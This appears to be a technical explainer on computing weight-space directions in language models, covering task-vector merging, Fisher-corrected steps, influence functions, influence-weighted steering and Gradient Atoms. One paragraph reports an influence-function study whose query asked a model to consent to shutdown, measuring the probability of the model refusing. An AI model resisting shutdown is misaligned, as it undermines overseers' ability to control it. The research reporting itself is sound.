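They then compared this prediction with the real merged model and divided the discrepancy by how far the merged model's outputs had moved from the original's. A ratio of zero means the effects add up perfectly. After rescaling all the vectors to the same length, they compared a code-and-safety pair with a code-and-mathematics pair in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ratio for code and safety was 6.0 percentage points higher on code prompts and 7.6 points higher on general instructions, but only 0.1 points higher on mathematics prompts. So the extra interference between two vectors can depend on the kind of text. The difference on code prompts persisted in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (4.9 points) and under full fine-tuning of a smaller Qwen model (4.4 points).

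The prompt's format mattered as much as its content. On a set of public code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues wrapped the same prompts in the instruction template used in fine-tuning, and was 12.5 in a chat template that fine-tuning had not used. They had predicted a different result for the chat template. A companion study attributes the fall to the ratio's denominator, not to a change in the underlying interaction, so a low ratio in the fine-tuning template does not prove that the vectors have stopped interfering. Testing whether the generated programs ran correctly did not reliably reveal the difference.

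*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) finds sets of tasks for which every merging method it tried fails, and attributes this mainly to incompatible internal representations. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), counting the parameters that two vectors push in opposite directions does little to predict which merges collapse. *DisTaC* (2025) finds that interference also arises when the vectors differ in length or the fine-tuned models have low confidence in their answers. However, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merges of unrelated public checkpoints often beat both the base model and the best single checkpoint in general capabilities. Task arithmetic kept the merged weights close to the base model's, which may explain why it did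 little damage.

Subtracting a direction needs a separate test, because a model may do worse on the target task only because it has become worse at everything. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) lowers accuracy on the target task as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of the performance on a control task. Zhu and colleagues tested only strengths between 0 and 1.2, so their findings do not cover subtraction.

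Fine-tuning also teaches the model things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the format of the training answers, and these end up in the vector. One remedy is to subtract the weights of one fine-tuned copy from those of another trained for the opposite behaviour, as Kasliwal and colleagues did for refusal. This cancels whatever both copies learned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues extract writing styles the same way in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. The two training sets have to match in everything but the behaviour, like the two sides of a contrastive pair.

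### The best step for a measurement function

The gradient $\nabla m$ of a measurement function $m(\theta)$ gives the direction in which $m$ rises fastest for a step of a given length. But length is a poor measure of how much a step changes the model's predictions, because they can be far more sensitive to some weights than to others.

The Fisher information matrix provides a better measure. To compute it, one runs the model on reference text, samples next tokens $\hat y$ from the model's own probabilities, and averages over the gradients of their log-probabilities:

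$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x;\theta) \, \nabla \log p(\hat y \mid x;\theta)^\top\right]$$

For a small step $\delta$, the product $\delta^\top F \delta$ is the average squared change in the log-probability of the sampled tokens. Half of it approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new predictions are from the old ones. So the problem is to raise $m$ as much as possible for a fixed cost $c$:

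$$\text{maximise } \nabla m^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta = c$$

At the best step, no small adjustment can raise the gain without raising the cost. The gradient of the gain, $\nabla m$, must therefore be a multiple of the gradient of the cost, $F\delta$. Writing $\nabla m = \mu F \delta$ and solving for the step gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\mu} F^{-1}\nabla m$$

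The budget $c$ determines only the number $\mu$, and thus the length of the step. The direction is always $F^{-1}\nabla m$.

For example, a model with two parameters might have the gradient $\nabla m = (2, 1)$ and a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 10 and 1. Raising the first parameter increases $m$ twice as fast as raising the second, but the first parameter's curvature is ten times as high. Dividing each gradient entry by the corresponding curvature gives $F^{-1}\nabla m = (0.2, 1)$.

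| Step | Predicted gain in $m$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (2, 1) | 5 | 20.5 |
| Plain gradient shortened to (0.37, 0.18) | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| Curvature-corrected, (0.2, 1) | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The corrected step raises $m$ about 50% more than the uncorrected step for the same penalty. It relies mainly on the second parameter, which affects $m$ less than the first but incurs a much smaller penalty for the same change.

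If a parameter has almost no effect on the reference predictions, its curvature is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large step. Practitioners therefore add a damping constant $\lambda$ to every curvature and use $(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla m$. With $\lambda = 1$, the toy direction becomes (0.18, 0.5). As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns back towards the plain gradient. The choice of reference text also matters, because a step that barely changes the model's predictions on encyclopedia articles can still ruin its ability to write code.

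### From a measurement function to training documents

The vector $F^{-1}\nabla m$ could be added directly to the weights, but so far it has mainly been used in influence functions to find the training documents that contribute to a behaviour. An influence function estimates how $m$ would change if one document counted slightly more during training.

Let $J$ be the average training loss. At fully trained parameters $\theta^*$ its gradient is zero. Giving document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the optimum by some $\delta$, and at the new optimum

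$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z) \approx H\delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z) = 0$$

where $H$ now contains the second derivatives of $J$. Hence $\delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, and the change in $m$ per unit of extra weight is

$$\mathcal{I}_m(z) = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

With $F$ in place of $H$, the influence of a document is the inner product of the curvature-corrected direction and the document's negative gradient. In the toy case, if document A has gradient (−5, 0) and document B has gradient (0, −1), plain gradients give A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. The corrected direction (0.2, 1) gives both a score of 1, because A would move the weights along a direction of high curvature, where it would have little effect.

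This derivation assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which does not happen in large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore use $F + \lambda I$. For language models trained in the standard way, $F$ equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to $H$ that never has negative curvature. They also interpret the score more modestly, as an estimate of the effect of fitting $z$ slightly better while keeping the parameters and the predictions on other data close to their current values. They warn that the score is a poor guide to the effect of full retraining and probably misses large reorganisations such as the formation of new circuits. An alternative in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) differentiates through the whole course of training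 and does not assume convergence.

### Making the Fisher matrix affordable

The Fisher matrix has one row and one column per parameter. For a single 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, it has 16 million rows and about 256 trillion entries. EKFAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues brought to large language models, uses three steps to avoid storing the full matrix.

1. It ignores interactions between different weight matrices, which leaves one block of $F$ for each matrix.
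2. It splits each block into two small matrices. At one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the input to the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. If $a$ and $g$ were independent, the block would be fully determined by $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix these hold 32 million numbers between them. To apply the inverse to a gradient $V$, arranged as a matrix, one computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. This is the older K-FAC approximation.
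3. It corrects the curvatures. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define a new set of axes, along which K-FAC takes the curvature to be a product of two eigenvalues. EKFAC keeps the axes but measures the average squared gradient along each one in a second pass over the data.

An example with a single weight shows why the correction matters. Suppose half the tokens have $a = 1$ and $g = 3$, and the other half have $a = 3$ and $g = 1$. The averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$ are both 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 25. But the gradient $ga$ is 3 at every token, so the true value is 9, which EKFAC measures directly. The damped direction is computed by rotating $\nabla m$ onto the new axes, dividing each entry by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotating the result back.

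Grosse and colleagues applied this only to feed-forward matrices and held the attention parameters fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this restriction on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Agreement with a slower reference calculation was 0.612 with all parameters and 0.523 with only the feed-forward ones.

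The fit happens once per model. After that, most of the compute goes into calculating a gradient for every candidate document, so Grosse and colleagues either preselected 10,000 documents that shared words with the query or processed many queries at once. One query was a request for a model to consent to being shut down, and the measurement function was the log-probability of a refusal. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, while in a 52-billion-parameter model they were related to it in meaning. Even so, documents had little influence unless phrases resembling the prompt came before phrases resembling the completion.

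### Influence scores as weights for activation steering

*Steering by Influence* combines a measurement function with contrastive texts. An ordinary average gives a text about giraffes the same weight as one that mentions a giraffe in passing, whereas influence scores can give more weight to the text about giraffes.

A set of prompts, each with two completions, defines the concept. One prompt describes someone seeing "an elegant tall" something through a window, and its completions are "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". The measurement function is the average log-probability per token of the first completion minus that of the second. The method scales the function's gradients to the same length, averages them, and corrects the result with EKFAC. It then gives each contrastive text a separate influence score at every layer, and a softmax converts the scores into positive weights that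 sum to 1.

For each number in the activation, the method sorts the values from both sets of texts, matches them by rank and fits a straight line from one set to the other. Steering therefore rescales each number as well as shifting it, whereas adding a single vector would only shift it. The experiments compare two existing ways of fitting the lines, with and without influence weights. AcT fits each layer separately, while LinEAS fits all layers together.

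For toxicity, the contrastive data were 2,000 toxic and 2,000 ordinary comments. The table shows the share of continuations that a judge model classified as toxic, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B: toxic | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.4% | 55.0% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
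| AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| AcT with influence weights | 3.1% | 43.8% | 17.7% | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| LinEAS with influence weights | 1.8% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 55.4% |

The LinEAS results are the best evidence for influence weighting, since toxicity fell sharply without a loss of exam accuracy. With AcT, influence weighting reduced toxicity but lowered Llama's exam accuracy to near chance.

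The other tasks gave less consistent results. One was to make the models write about each of seven objects, such as balloons and churches, using about 700 sentences per object. Influence weights raised the average success of LinEAS from 54% to 58% on Gemma and from 29% to 42% on Llama, with wide variation between objects. AcT with influence weights destroyed Llama's fluency, and the object appeared in only 3% of continuations, no more than without steering. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma ranked the correct answer first 20.9% of the time without steering. With 32 contrastive pairs, AcT raised this to 24.5%, or 27.8% with influence weights. With 1,024 pairs, both versions scored about 25.5%. On Llama, influence weights improved the score with 32 pairs but lowered it with 1,024. Each TruthfulQA score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so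 the pattern is only suggestive.

All these comparisons use the same nominal strength, so a method that changes the model more will tend to look better on the target and worse on everything else. *Steering by Influence* leaves comparisons at equal perplexity or capability to future work. It also estimates curvature from only 100 Wikipedia extracts. Its ranking of the texts by influence score correlated only weakly (0.32) with a ranking by similarity to a contrastive vector, so the scores do contain something different from activations. But that comparison replaces both gradients and curvature, so we can't tell from it how much the curvature correction contributes.

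### From an internal change to new training data

A developer can also start from a desired change inside the model and compute which training data would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the model's internal structure by a list of measurements $\mu$, such as how far one attention head's weights can vary before the loss rises. They estimate a matrix $\chi$ whose entries give the change in each measurement when one kind of data gets slightly more weight. A small change $dh$ in the data mixture then produces the internal change $d\mu = \chi\, dh$. Inverting this relation gives the smallest change in the mixture that should have the desired effect:

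$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

The symbol $\chi^\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse for matrices that have none.

This was tested on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. The circuit is a set of attention heads that continue repeated phrases. Removing the relevant tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Counting those tokens four times in the loss made the circuit form earlier and more strongly.

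In another experiment, small transformers learned to recognise correctly nested parentheses. The cruder rule of counting opening and closing brackets fitted the training data equally well. On sequences where the two rules disagree, a model that checks nesting scores near 1 and a model that counts scores near 0. The average score over 100 models was 0.310. Adding sequences chosen to make nesting harder to represent lowered it to 0.004, and adding sequences chosen to make counting harder to represent raised it to 0.497. However, the sequences meant to make counting harder actually made both rules simpler to represent, nesting more than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear prediction.

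### What the user has to know beforehand

| Route | What the user must know | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pairs | How texts with and without the behaviour read, and what else might differ between them | Access to activations |
| Weight differences | Which training examples teach the behaviour or its opposite | The means to fine-tune copies of one base model |
| Measurement function | A prompt and completion, or another formula, that reveals the behaviour | Gradients, and reference text that represents what should stay unchanged |
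| *Steering by Influence* | Completions that define the concept, and which texts show it | Gradients, reference text and access to activations |
| *Patterning* | Which internal structure to change and how to measure it | Control of the training data, and the means to retrain |

Contrastive pairs are the simplest method, but the user has to notice every accidental difference between the two sets. A measurement function may need only one completion, though *Steering by Influence* averages over many because a single pair also captures its particular wording. Influence functions can rank unlabelled documents, but only against a behaviour that someone has already named. Rosser doesn't need a named behaviour and looks for the update directions that groups of fine-tuning documents share.

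## How does dictionary learning on training gradients produce a weight direction?

Rosser's method, Gradient Atoms, computes the loss gradient of each fine-tuning document, compresses and rescales the gradients, and searches for a set of vectors, called atoms, that reconstruct them as sparse sums. To steer the model, one maps an atom back to the full space of trainable parameters and adds the result to those parameters. Most of these steps are standard. Mapping the atom back is the least well specified, and the possible ways of doing it give quite different directions.

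### Why sums instead of groups

Other researchers had clustered gradients before Gradient Atoms. Matena and Raffel (2023) explain the reasoning in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. If the same part of a network processes two examples, both gradients should be large in that part's parameters, so a cluster of similar gradients would correspond to one piece of the model's behaviour.

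Clustering is limited because each example can belong to only one cluster. A request for five synonyms in a bulleted list calls for both vocabulary and bullets, but a clustering algorithm has to put it under one or the other. According to Matena and Raffel, this is why earlier studies clustered only cases where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently, which favoured simple linguistic patterns.

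Dictionary learning can represent a single request with separate coefficients for vocabulary and bullet points. The technique is older than language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to Olshausen and Field, and it was first used to explain natural images as sparse combinations of factors, which were biological neurons.

### From a document to 6,800 numbers

Rosser used 5,000 documents and Gemma-3 4B IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 4 billion parameters. A rank-8 LoRA adapter covered the attention query and value matrices in each of the model's 34 layers. The query matrix affects which earlier tokens each token draws information from, and the value matrix affects what that information is. The adapter has two thin factors per matrix, which makes 136 modules with 2.2 million trainable parameters in total.

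Four steps turn document $x_i$ into a short vector.

1. Compute the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the LoRA parameters:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(x_i; \theta) \in \mathbb{R}^{2{,}200{,}000}$$

2. Project it onto the directions of highest curvature. EKFAC supplies a set of axes for each module and a curvature for each axis. The columns of $U$ are the axes with the highest curvatures, and 6,800 of them over 136 modules works out at 50 per module:

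$$p_i = U^\top g_i \in \mathbb{R}^{6{,}800}$$

3. Divide each coordinate by the square root of its curvature. With the curvatures (the eigenvalues) on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, this is

$$z_i = \Lambda^{-1/2} p_i$$

4. Scale the result to length 1:

$$\hat z_i = z_i / \|z_i\|$$

The third step, whitening, puts all the axes on the same scale. Suppose a model has two parameters, with eigenvalues 16 and 1. The curvature along an axis is roughly the average squared gradient along it, so a typical gradient has size 4 on the first axis and size 1 on the second. Whitening divides by these sizes, so it turns one document's gradient of (4, 1) into (1, 1) and another's gradient of (4, −1) into (1, −1). The raw gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.88 because the first axis dominates both, while the whitened gradients have a cosine similarity of zero.

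Whitening also ties the method to influence functions. Before the scaling to length 1, the inner product of two documents' vectors is

$$z_i \cdot z_k = g_i^\top U \Lambda^{-1} U^\top g_k$$

This is the curvature-corrected inner product that influence functions use to compare a document with a query, restricted to the 6,800 axes. Two documents have a large positive product if a curvature-corrected training step on one would lower the loss on the other. Here every document serves as a query for all the others.

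The last step prevents a few documents from dominating the search. Matena and Raffel, who decompose a related quantity, normalise their examples for the same reason and report that the largest ones are usually atypical.

Projection loses much more information than the other steps, since it keeps only 50 of about 16,000 axes in each module. Keeping the axes of highest curvature favours directions in which many documents have large gradients. A behaviour that appears in only a handful of documents adds little to the average, so its direction may not be among the 50, which is a drawback for discovering rare behaviours. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a model's loss of safety behaviour to its training data, instead compresses gradients with fixed random matrices. Random projection preserves inner products in expectation for all directions, so it does not favour common behaviours over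 rare ones, but it adds noise to every comparison.

The first step also requires a LoRA adapter that has already had some training. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix $W + BA$, the chain rule gives $GA^\top$ as the gradient for $B$ and $B^\top G$ as the gradient for $A$. LoRA training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the gradient for $A$ is also zero at that point.

### Finding and ranking the atoms

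The search for atoms minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

$$\min_{c,\,d} \; \sum_i \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\| \hat z_i - \sum_{j=1}^{500} c_{ij} d_j \Big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{500} |c_{ij}| \right), \qquad \|d_j\| = 1$$

Rosser chose 500 atoms, too few to rebuild every possible gradient in 6,800 dimensions, so the search selects the patterns that reduce the error most across the 5,000 documents.

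The penalty $\gamma$ (which Rosser calls α, the letter for strength elsewhere) determines how closely a document must match an atom to get a nonzero coefficient. With a single atom and a positive overlap, the best coefficient is $\max(\hat z_i \cdot d_j - \gamma, \, 0)$. This formula shows why penalties of 0.01 and 1.0 are less attractive than the 0.1 used for the published atoms. A penalty of 1.0 sets every coefficient to zero, because two unit vectors cannot overlap by more than 1. A penalty of 0.01 is too small because a random direction in 6,800 dimensions typically overlaps with a given vector by about 0.012. Roughly two-fifths of random atoms would get through by chance, and the sums would no longer be sparse. A penalty of 0.1 excludes chance overlaps of this size, but real gradients are not spread evenly over all dimensions, so their chance overlaps will be larger than this calculation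 suggests.

To rank the atoms, Rosser takes the documents most strongly associated with each one and averages the cosine similarities between their raw gradients. For $n$ documents, this atom coherence is

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{g_i \cdot g_k}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_k\|}$$

If each gradient consists of a part common to the whole group and a remainder unrelated to the other gradients, the coherence is the share of squared length in the common part. A coherence of 0.7 means that the documents' gradients point in largely the same direction, while at 0.1, nine-tenths of each gradient's squared length is unrelated to the others.

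### What the pipeline costs

Extracting the gradients took 170 seconds on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. The remaining steps ran on a CPU and took about 5 minutes for projection, 15 for dictionary learning and 5 for coherence. Rosser puts the total at about 25 minutes, though the steps add up to about 28. These times exclude training the adapter and estimating the curvature, which Rosser did separately on the full training set.

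This is practical because the adapter is small. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 5,000 gradients of 2.2 million entries take up 44 GB, and their projected versions take up 136 MB. Gradients for all 4 billion parameters of the model would take up about 80 TB, but projecting each gradient as it is computed avoids storing them. *Follow the Gradient* does this by projecting the two vectors in each token's term $g_t h_t^\top$ separately, so the full matrix never exists. The same method works for EKFAC axes, because each axis is an outer product $u w^\top$ and the document's coordinate along it is $\sum_t (u \cdot g_t)(w \cdot h_t)$.

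Once the dictionary has been learned, studying another behaviour requires no further computation, whereas an influence function needs a new round of scoring for each query. Labelling the atoms by hand takes more effort than the computation. Rosser labelled the top 50 atoms by reading the 20 most strongly associated documents for each, up to 1,000 readings in total. Labelling all 500 atoms this way would take up to 10,000.

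### Mapping an atom back to the weights

An atom is a list of 6,800 numbers in whitened coordinates, while the adapter has 2.2 million parameters. Multiplying by $U$ takes the atom back to the full parameter space but does not determine how to handle the whitening. Rosser describes this step only as reversing the projection, so more than one formula fits the description.

In the toy case, whitening turned the gradient (4, 1) into (1, 1). Suppose an atom points along (1, 1). One option is to undo the whitening by multiplying by the square roots of the eigenvalues, which returns the original gradient direction (4, 1). Another is to divide by the square roots again, which gives (0.25, 1). This is the Newton-like direction $F^{-1}g$, which also raises a measurement function with the smallest penalty. A third option is to use (1, 1) unchanged.

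The angle between (4, 1) and (0.25, 1) is 62 degrees, which is large enough to matter. The table scales each option so that $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta = 1$ and gives the predicted change in loss on the document with gradient (4, 1).

| Treatment of the whitening | Formula | Toy direction | Change in loss at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo it | $U\Lambda^{1/2}d$ | (4, 1) | 1.50 |
| Leave it | $Ud$ | (1, 1) | 1.71 |
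| Divide again | $U\Lambda^{-1/2}d$ | (0.25, 1) | 2.00 |

There is a good general argument for dividing again. The first-order change in a document's loss is $g_i \cdot \Delta$. If $\Delta = U\Lambda^{-1/2}d$, this equals

$$g_i^\top U \Lambda^{-1/2} d = z_i \cdot d$$

which is the document's overlap with the atom in the coordinates where the search took place. Documents that resemble the atom respond strongly to the change, and documents at right angles to it do not respond. If one undoes the whitening instead, the change is $z_i^\top \Lambda d$, which is mostly about the axes of high curvature. A document can then respond strongly even if it has no overlap with the atom. Dividing again also gives every atom the same predicted cost of ½ at strength 1, which makes strengths comparable between atoms.

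However, the most literal meaning of "reversing" is undoing the whitening, which returns something close to an ordinary training gradient. Rosser's released code can be checked to establish which version produced the published steering vectors. Until someone does this, it is unsafe to call the vectors either plain gradients or Newton steps, or to reuse their strengths in another implementation.

Whichever formula one uses, it cannot recover the parts of the gradients that the projection removed. Matena and Raffel face a harder version of this problem because their projection is random. They recover a parameter vector through compressed sensing, which searches for a vector with few nonzero entries that would have produced the observed projection. This assumes that the relevant parameters are sparse. Using EKFAC axes avoids that assumption, but the result is always a combination of the 6,800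 directions chosen at the start.

Lowering a document's loss means moving the weights against its gradient, as in the update $\theta - \alpha g$ that *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) uses to teach a model the contents of a stored document. Subtracting an atom should therefore strengthen the behaviour of documents with positive coefficients, and adding it should weaken that behaviour. But unless the coefficients are constrained to be non-negative, reversing the signs of an atom and all its coefficients gives an equally good reconstruction. One therefore has to check the signs of the coefficients of the atom's documents before interpreting the effect of adding or subtracting it.

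### Why doubling the strength does not double the change

The resulting vector contains a change $\Delta B$ to one LoRA factor and a change $\Delta A$ to the other. The model multiplies the factors together, so the correction to the frozen matrix becomes

$$(B + \alpha\Delta B)(A + \alpha\Delta A) = BA + \alpha(\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A) + \alpha^2\,\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

Adding a direction directly to $W$ does not produce the last term. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, $B = 0.2$ and $A = 1$, and both changes are 0.1, the change in $BA$ has a linear part of $0.12\alpha$ and a cross-term of $0.01\alpha^2$.

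| Strength α | Linear part | Actual change in $BA$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −1 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| −10 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The cross-term is small at low strengths, but it pushes the weights the same way whether the strength is positive or negative. At a strength of +10 it almost doubles the change, at −10 it nearly cancels it, and at −12 the product $BA$ returns exactly to its starting value. If a positive strength works and the matching negative one does not, the cross-term may be the cause. A developer who wants the change to scale linearly with strength can compute $\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A$ and store it as a separate update of rank at most 16.

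The plain gradient direction also depends on how the two factors are scaled, which is arbitrary. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged, but it halves the gradient for $B$ and doubles the gradient for $A$. Adding the plain gradient direction after this rescaling shifts the balance between the changes to $B$ and $A$ by a factor of 16, measured in the original units. The Newton-like direction is unaffected because the curvatures change along with the gradients, which is another reason to prefer dividing by the square roots again.

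### The tasks behind the top atoms

Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The table shows some of the top 50 atoms and the number of documents each was active in.

| Rank | Coherence | Active documents | Rosser's label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 139 | Trivia with one-word or numeric answers |
| 2 | 0.672 | 110 | Grammar and sentence editing |
| 3 | 0.647 | 156 | Yes/no and true/false questions |
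| 4 | 0.643 | 124 | Simple arithmetic |
| 5 | 0.614 | 176 | Sorting items into several categories |
| 6 | 0.499 | 88 | Changing a sentence's voice, tense or language |
| 14 | 0.230 | 57 | Asking for missing input |
| 16 | 0.201 | 25 | Writing code |
| 23 | 0.154 | 45 | Essays and other long texts |
| 38 | 0.111 | 47 | Refusing unclear input |
| 41 | 0.103 | 143 | Bulleted lists |
| 43 | 0.102 | 9 | SQL, regular expressions and technical expressions |

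The labels describe kinds of task. None of the top 50 atoms is for history, medicine or sport, although trivia and general-knowledge questions cover many such subjects. Rosser relates this to a 2024 finding by Ruis and colleagues that models learn from training data mainly by drawing on procedural knowledge, meaning examples of how to do something.

Several atoms overlap heavily but differ in level of detail. Arithmetic has separate atoms for simple sums (0.643), multi-step problems and unit conversions (0.395), word problems (0.118), and calculations such as greatest common factors (0.117). Three atoms concern grammar correction, and at least six concern code. Bulleted and numbered lists have an atom each, and a broader atom covers brainstorming lists. The 500 atoms are therefore not a count of the model's behaviours, and a search for fewer atoms might well have merged some of these.

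The atom for missing input is the most interesting one for discovering unexpected behaviour. Some documents give an instruction to edit or summarise a text but omit the text, and the answer asks the user to provide it. Only 57 documents, about 1% of the total, activate this atom. A developer could easily overlook this behaviour, whereas most of the other atoms correspond to tasks that anyone would list after skimming the data.

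### Tasks or answer formats?

Documents with the same task often have the same answer format, so it isn't clear whether an atom represents the task or the format. Four of the five most coherent atoms involve very short answers. Coherence is 0.165 for multi-sentence explanations, 0.154 for essays and 0.105 for Python functions. A document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so two answers of "yes" push the model towards the same output, while two essays contain hundreds of different words whose effects partly cancel. High coherence could therefore reflect short answers as much as shared reasoning.

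Other research on gradients makes the concern more serious. *Retrievable Gradients* warns that the raw gradient of a document mainly improves the model's ability to reproduce its wording, because next-token prediction rewards exact continuation. It addresses this by training the model and the step sizes beforehand so that the same gradient also helps the model answer questions. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar bias in influence functions. When the query is a single test example, they tend to pick out training texts that share its words, and a simple keyword search can find the sources of facts about as well.

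Format cannot be the whole explanation. Atoms for extracting a single word from the input and for one-word vocabulary exercises also involve short answers, yet they score only 0.106 and 0.095. Grammar editing scores near the top even though its answers are whole sentences. Those answers repeat most of the input, so the common pattern may be copying. To separate the explanations, one could write arithmetic problems with full-sentence answers and check whether they activate the arithmetic atom.

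The choice of trainable matrices could also favour tasks over topics. The adapter changes only the attention query and value matrices, so the gradients don't show how training would change the feed-forward blocks. If topical knowledge is stored mainly in those blocks, decomposing their gradients might give quite different results.

### The other 457 atoms

Some of the 457 atoms with a coherence of 0.1 or less are probably noise. The search has to return 500 atoms even if the data contain fewer than 500 patterns, and the surplus atoms can fit coincidental details of particular documents. But low coherence alone doesn't prove that an atom is meaningless.

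A sparse sum is useful when a document combines several ingredients, but such documents lower an atom's coherence. Suppose each gradient is made of ten equal and unrelated parts, and a group of documents has exactly one part in common. An atom could match that part perfectly and still have a coherence of only 0.1. Coherence suits clusters, where documents are supposed to be similar overall, but it underrates atoms that capture a single shared ingredient.

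Coherence also uses raw gradients, although the search uses whitened ones. For example, with the earlier eigenvalues of 16 and 1, two documents might have gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which match on the second axis and are opposite on the first. Whitening turns them into (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so an atom along the second axis describes both quite well. But the raw gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.6. An atom for a consistent pattern in lower-curvature directions can therefore rank at the bottom. The opposite error is also possible, because documents whose gradients match only on one dominant axis can have high coherence, as (4, 1) and (4, −1) did.

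The 43 atoms above 0.1 are active 4,570 times in total, or slightly less than once per document on average. This suggests that the top atoms leave much of the difference between documents unexplained. The rest must be in the remaining atoms or in the reconstruction error.

Three checks that need little compute would help sort these atoms. The average cosine similarity of randomly chosen documents would provide a baseline, since texts from one fine-tuning set may have similar gradients even when their tasks differ. Computing coherence on the whitened vectors would remove the mismatch between the search and the ranking. Repeating the search from other random starting points would show which atoms recur. An atom that appears in only one run out of ten would be a poor basis for claims about what the model learned, even if its documents seem to share a theme. Sparse autoencoders have a similar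 known problem, since two of them can learn different features from the same data. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a training method to make their features more stable.

Adding an atom to the weights tests it more directly than any of these statistics do. The bulleted-list atom was only just above the 0.1 threshold but had a large effect on the model's answers, so atoms just below the threshold may also affect them.

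## What happened when the learned directions were added to the weights?

Rosser added five atoms to the fine-tuned model, one at a time, and counted how often its answers showed the behaviour each atom was supposed to represent. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. No other atom raised the frequency of its behaviour by more than 16 percentage points, but four of the five could reduce it to 8% or less.

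### The test and its results

Rosser picked the five atoms by hand from the 50 most coherent, to cover a range of coherence scores and behaviours, so the test does not show what share of the 500 atoms can steer the model. Rosser mapped each atom back to 2.2 million parameters and multiplied it by each of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Because an atom's sign is arbitrary, Rosser tried both adding each result to the adapter and subtracting it.

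This produced ten altered models per atom, which Rosser compared with the unaltered one. Each model answered 100 questions written for that atom. About 60 of them invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral. A regular expression, which is a text pattern that a program can search for, then decided whether an answer showed the behaviour:

- A yes/no answer had to start with "yes", "no", "true" or "false".
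- A code answer had to contain a marked-off code block.
- A request for missing input had to contain a phrase asking for clarification.
- A bulleted list needed at least two lines starting with a bullet mark, and the rule for numbered lists was similar.

The table gives the unsteered rate and the highest and lowest rates among the ten altered models.

| Behaviour | Atom coherence | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest |
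|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Requests for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

### "Refusal" here means asking for missing input

Rosser calls the third behaviour "systematic refusal", but the answers in the atom's documents ask for input that the user left out. The experiment did not test whether the model declines harmful requests, so the fall from 50% to 0% is not evidence that the atom can remove a model's safety training.

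The change also didn't improve the model. At a strength of 5, the model answered incomplete requests with "Okay.", which doesn't tell the user that anything is missing. The opposite sign raised the rate by only 5 points and made the answers longer. Rosser suggests that the atom may represent the difference between terse and verbose answers. If so, its label describes the documents where the atom turned up rather than its effect on the model.

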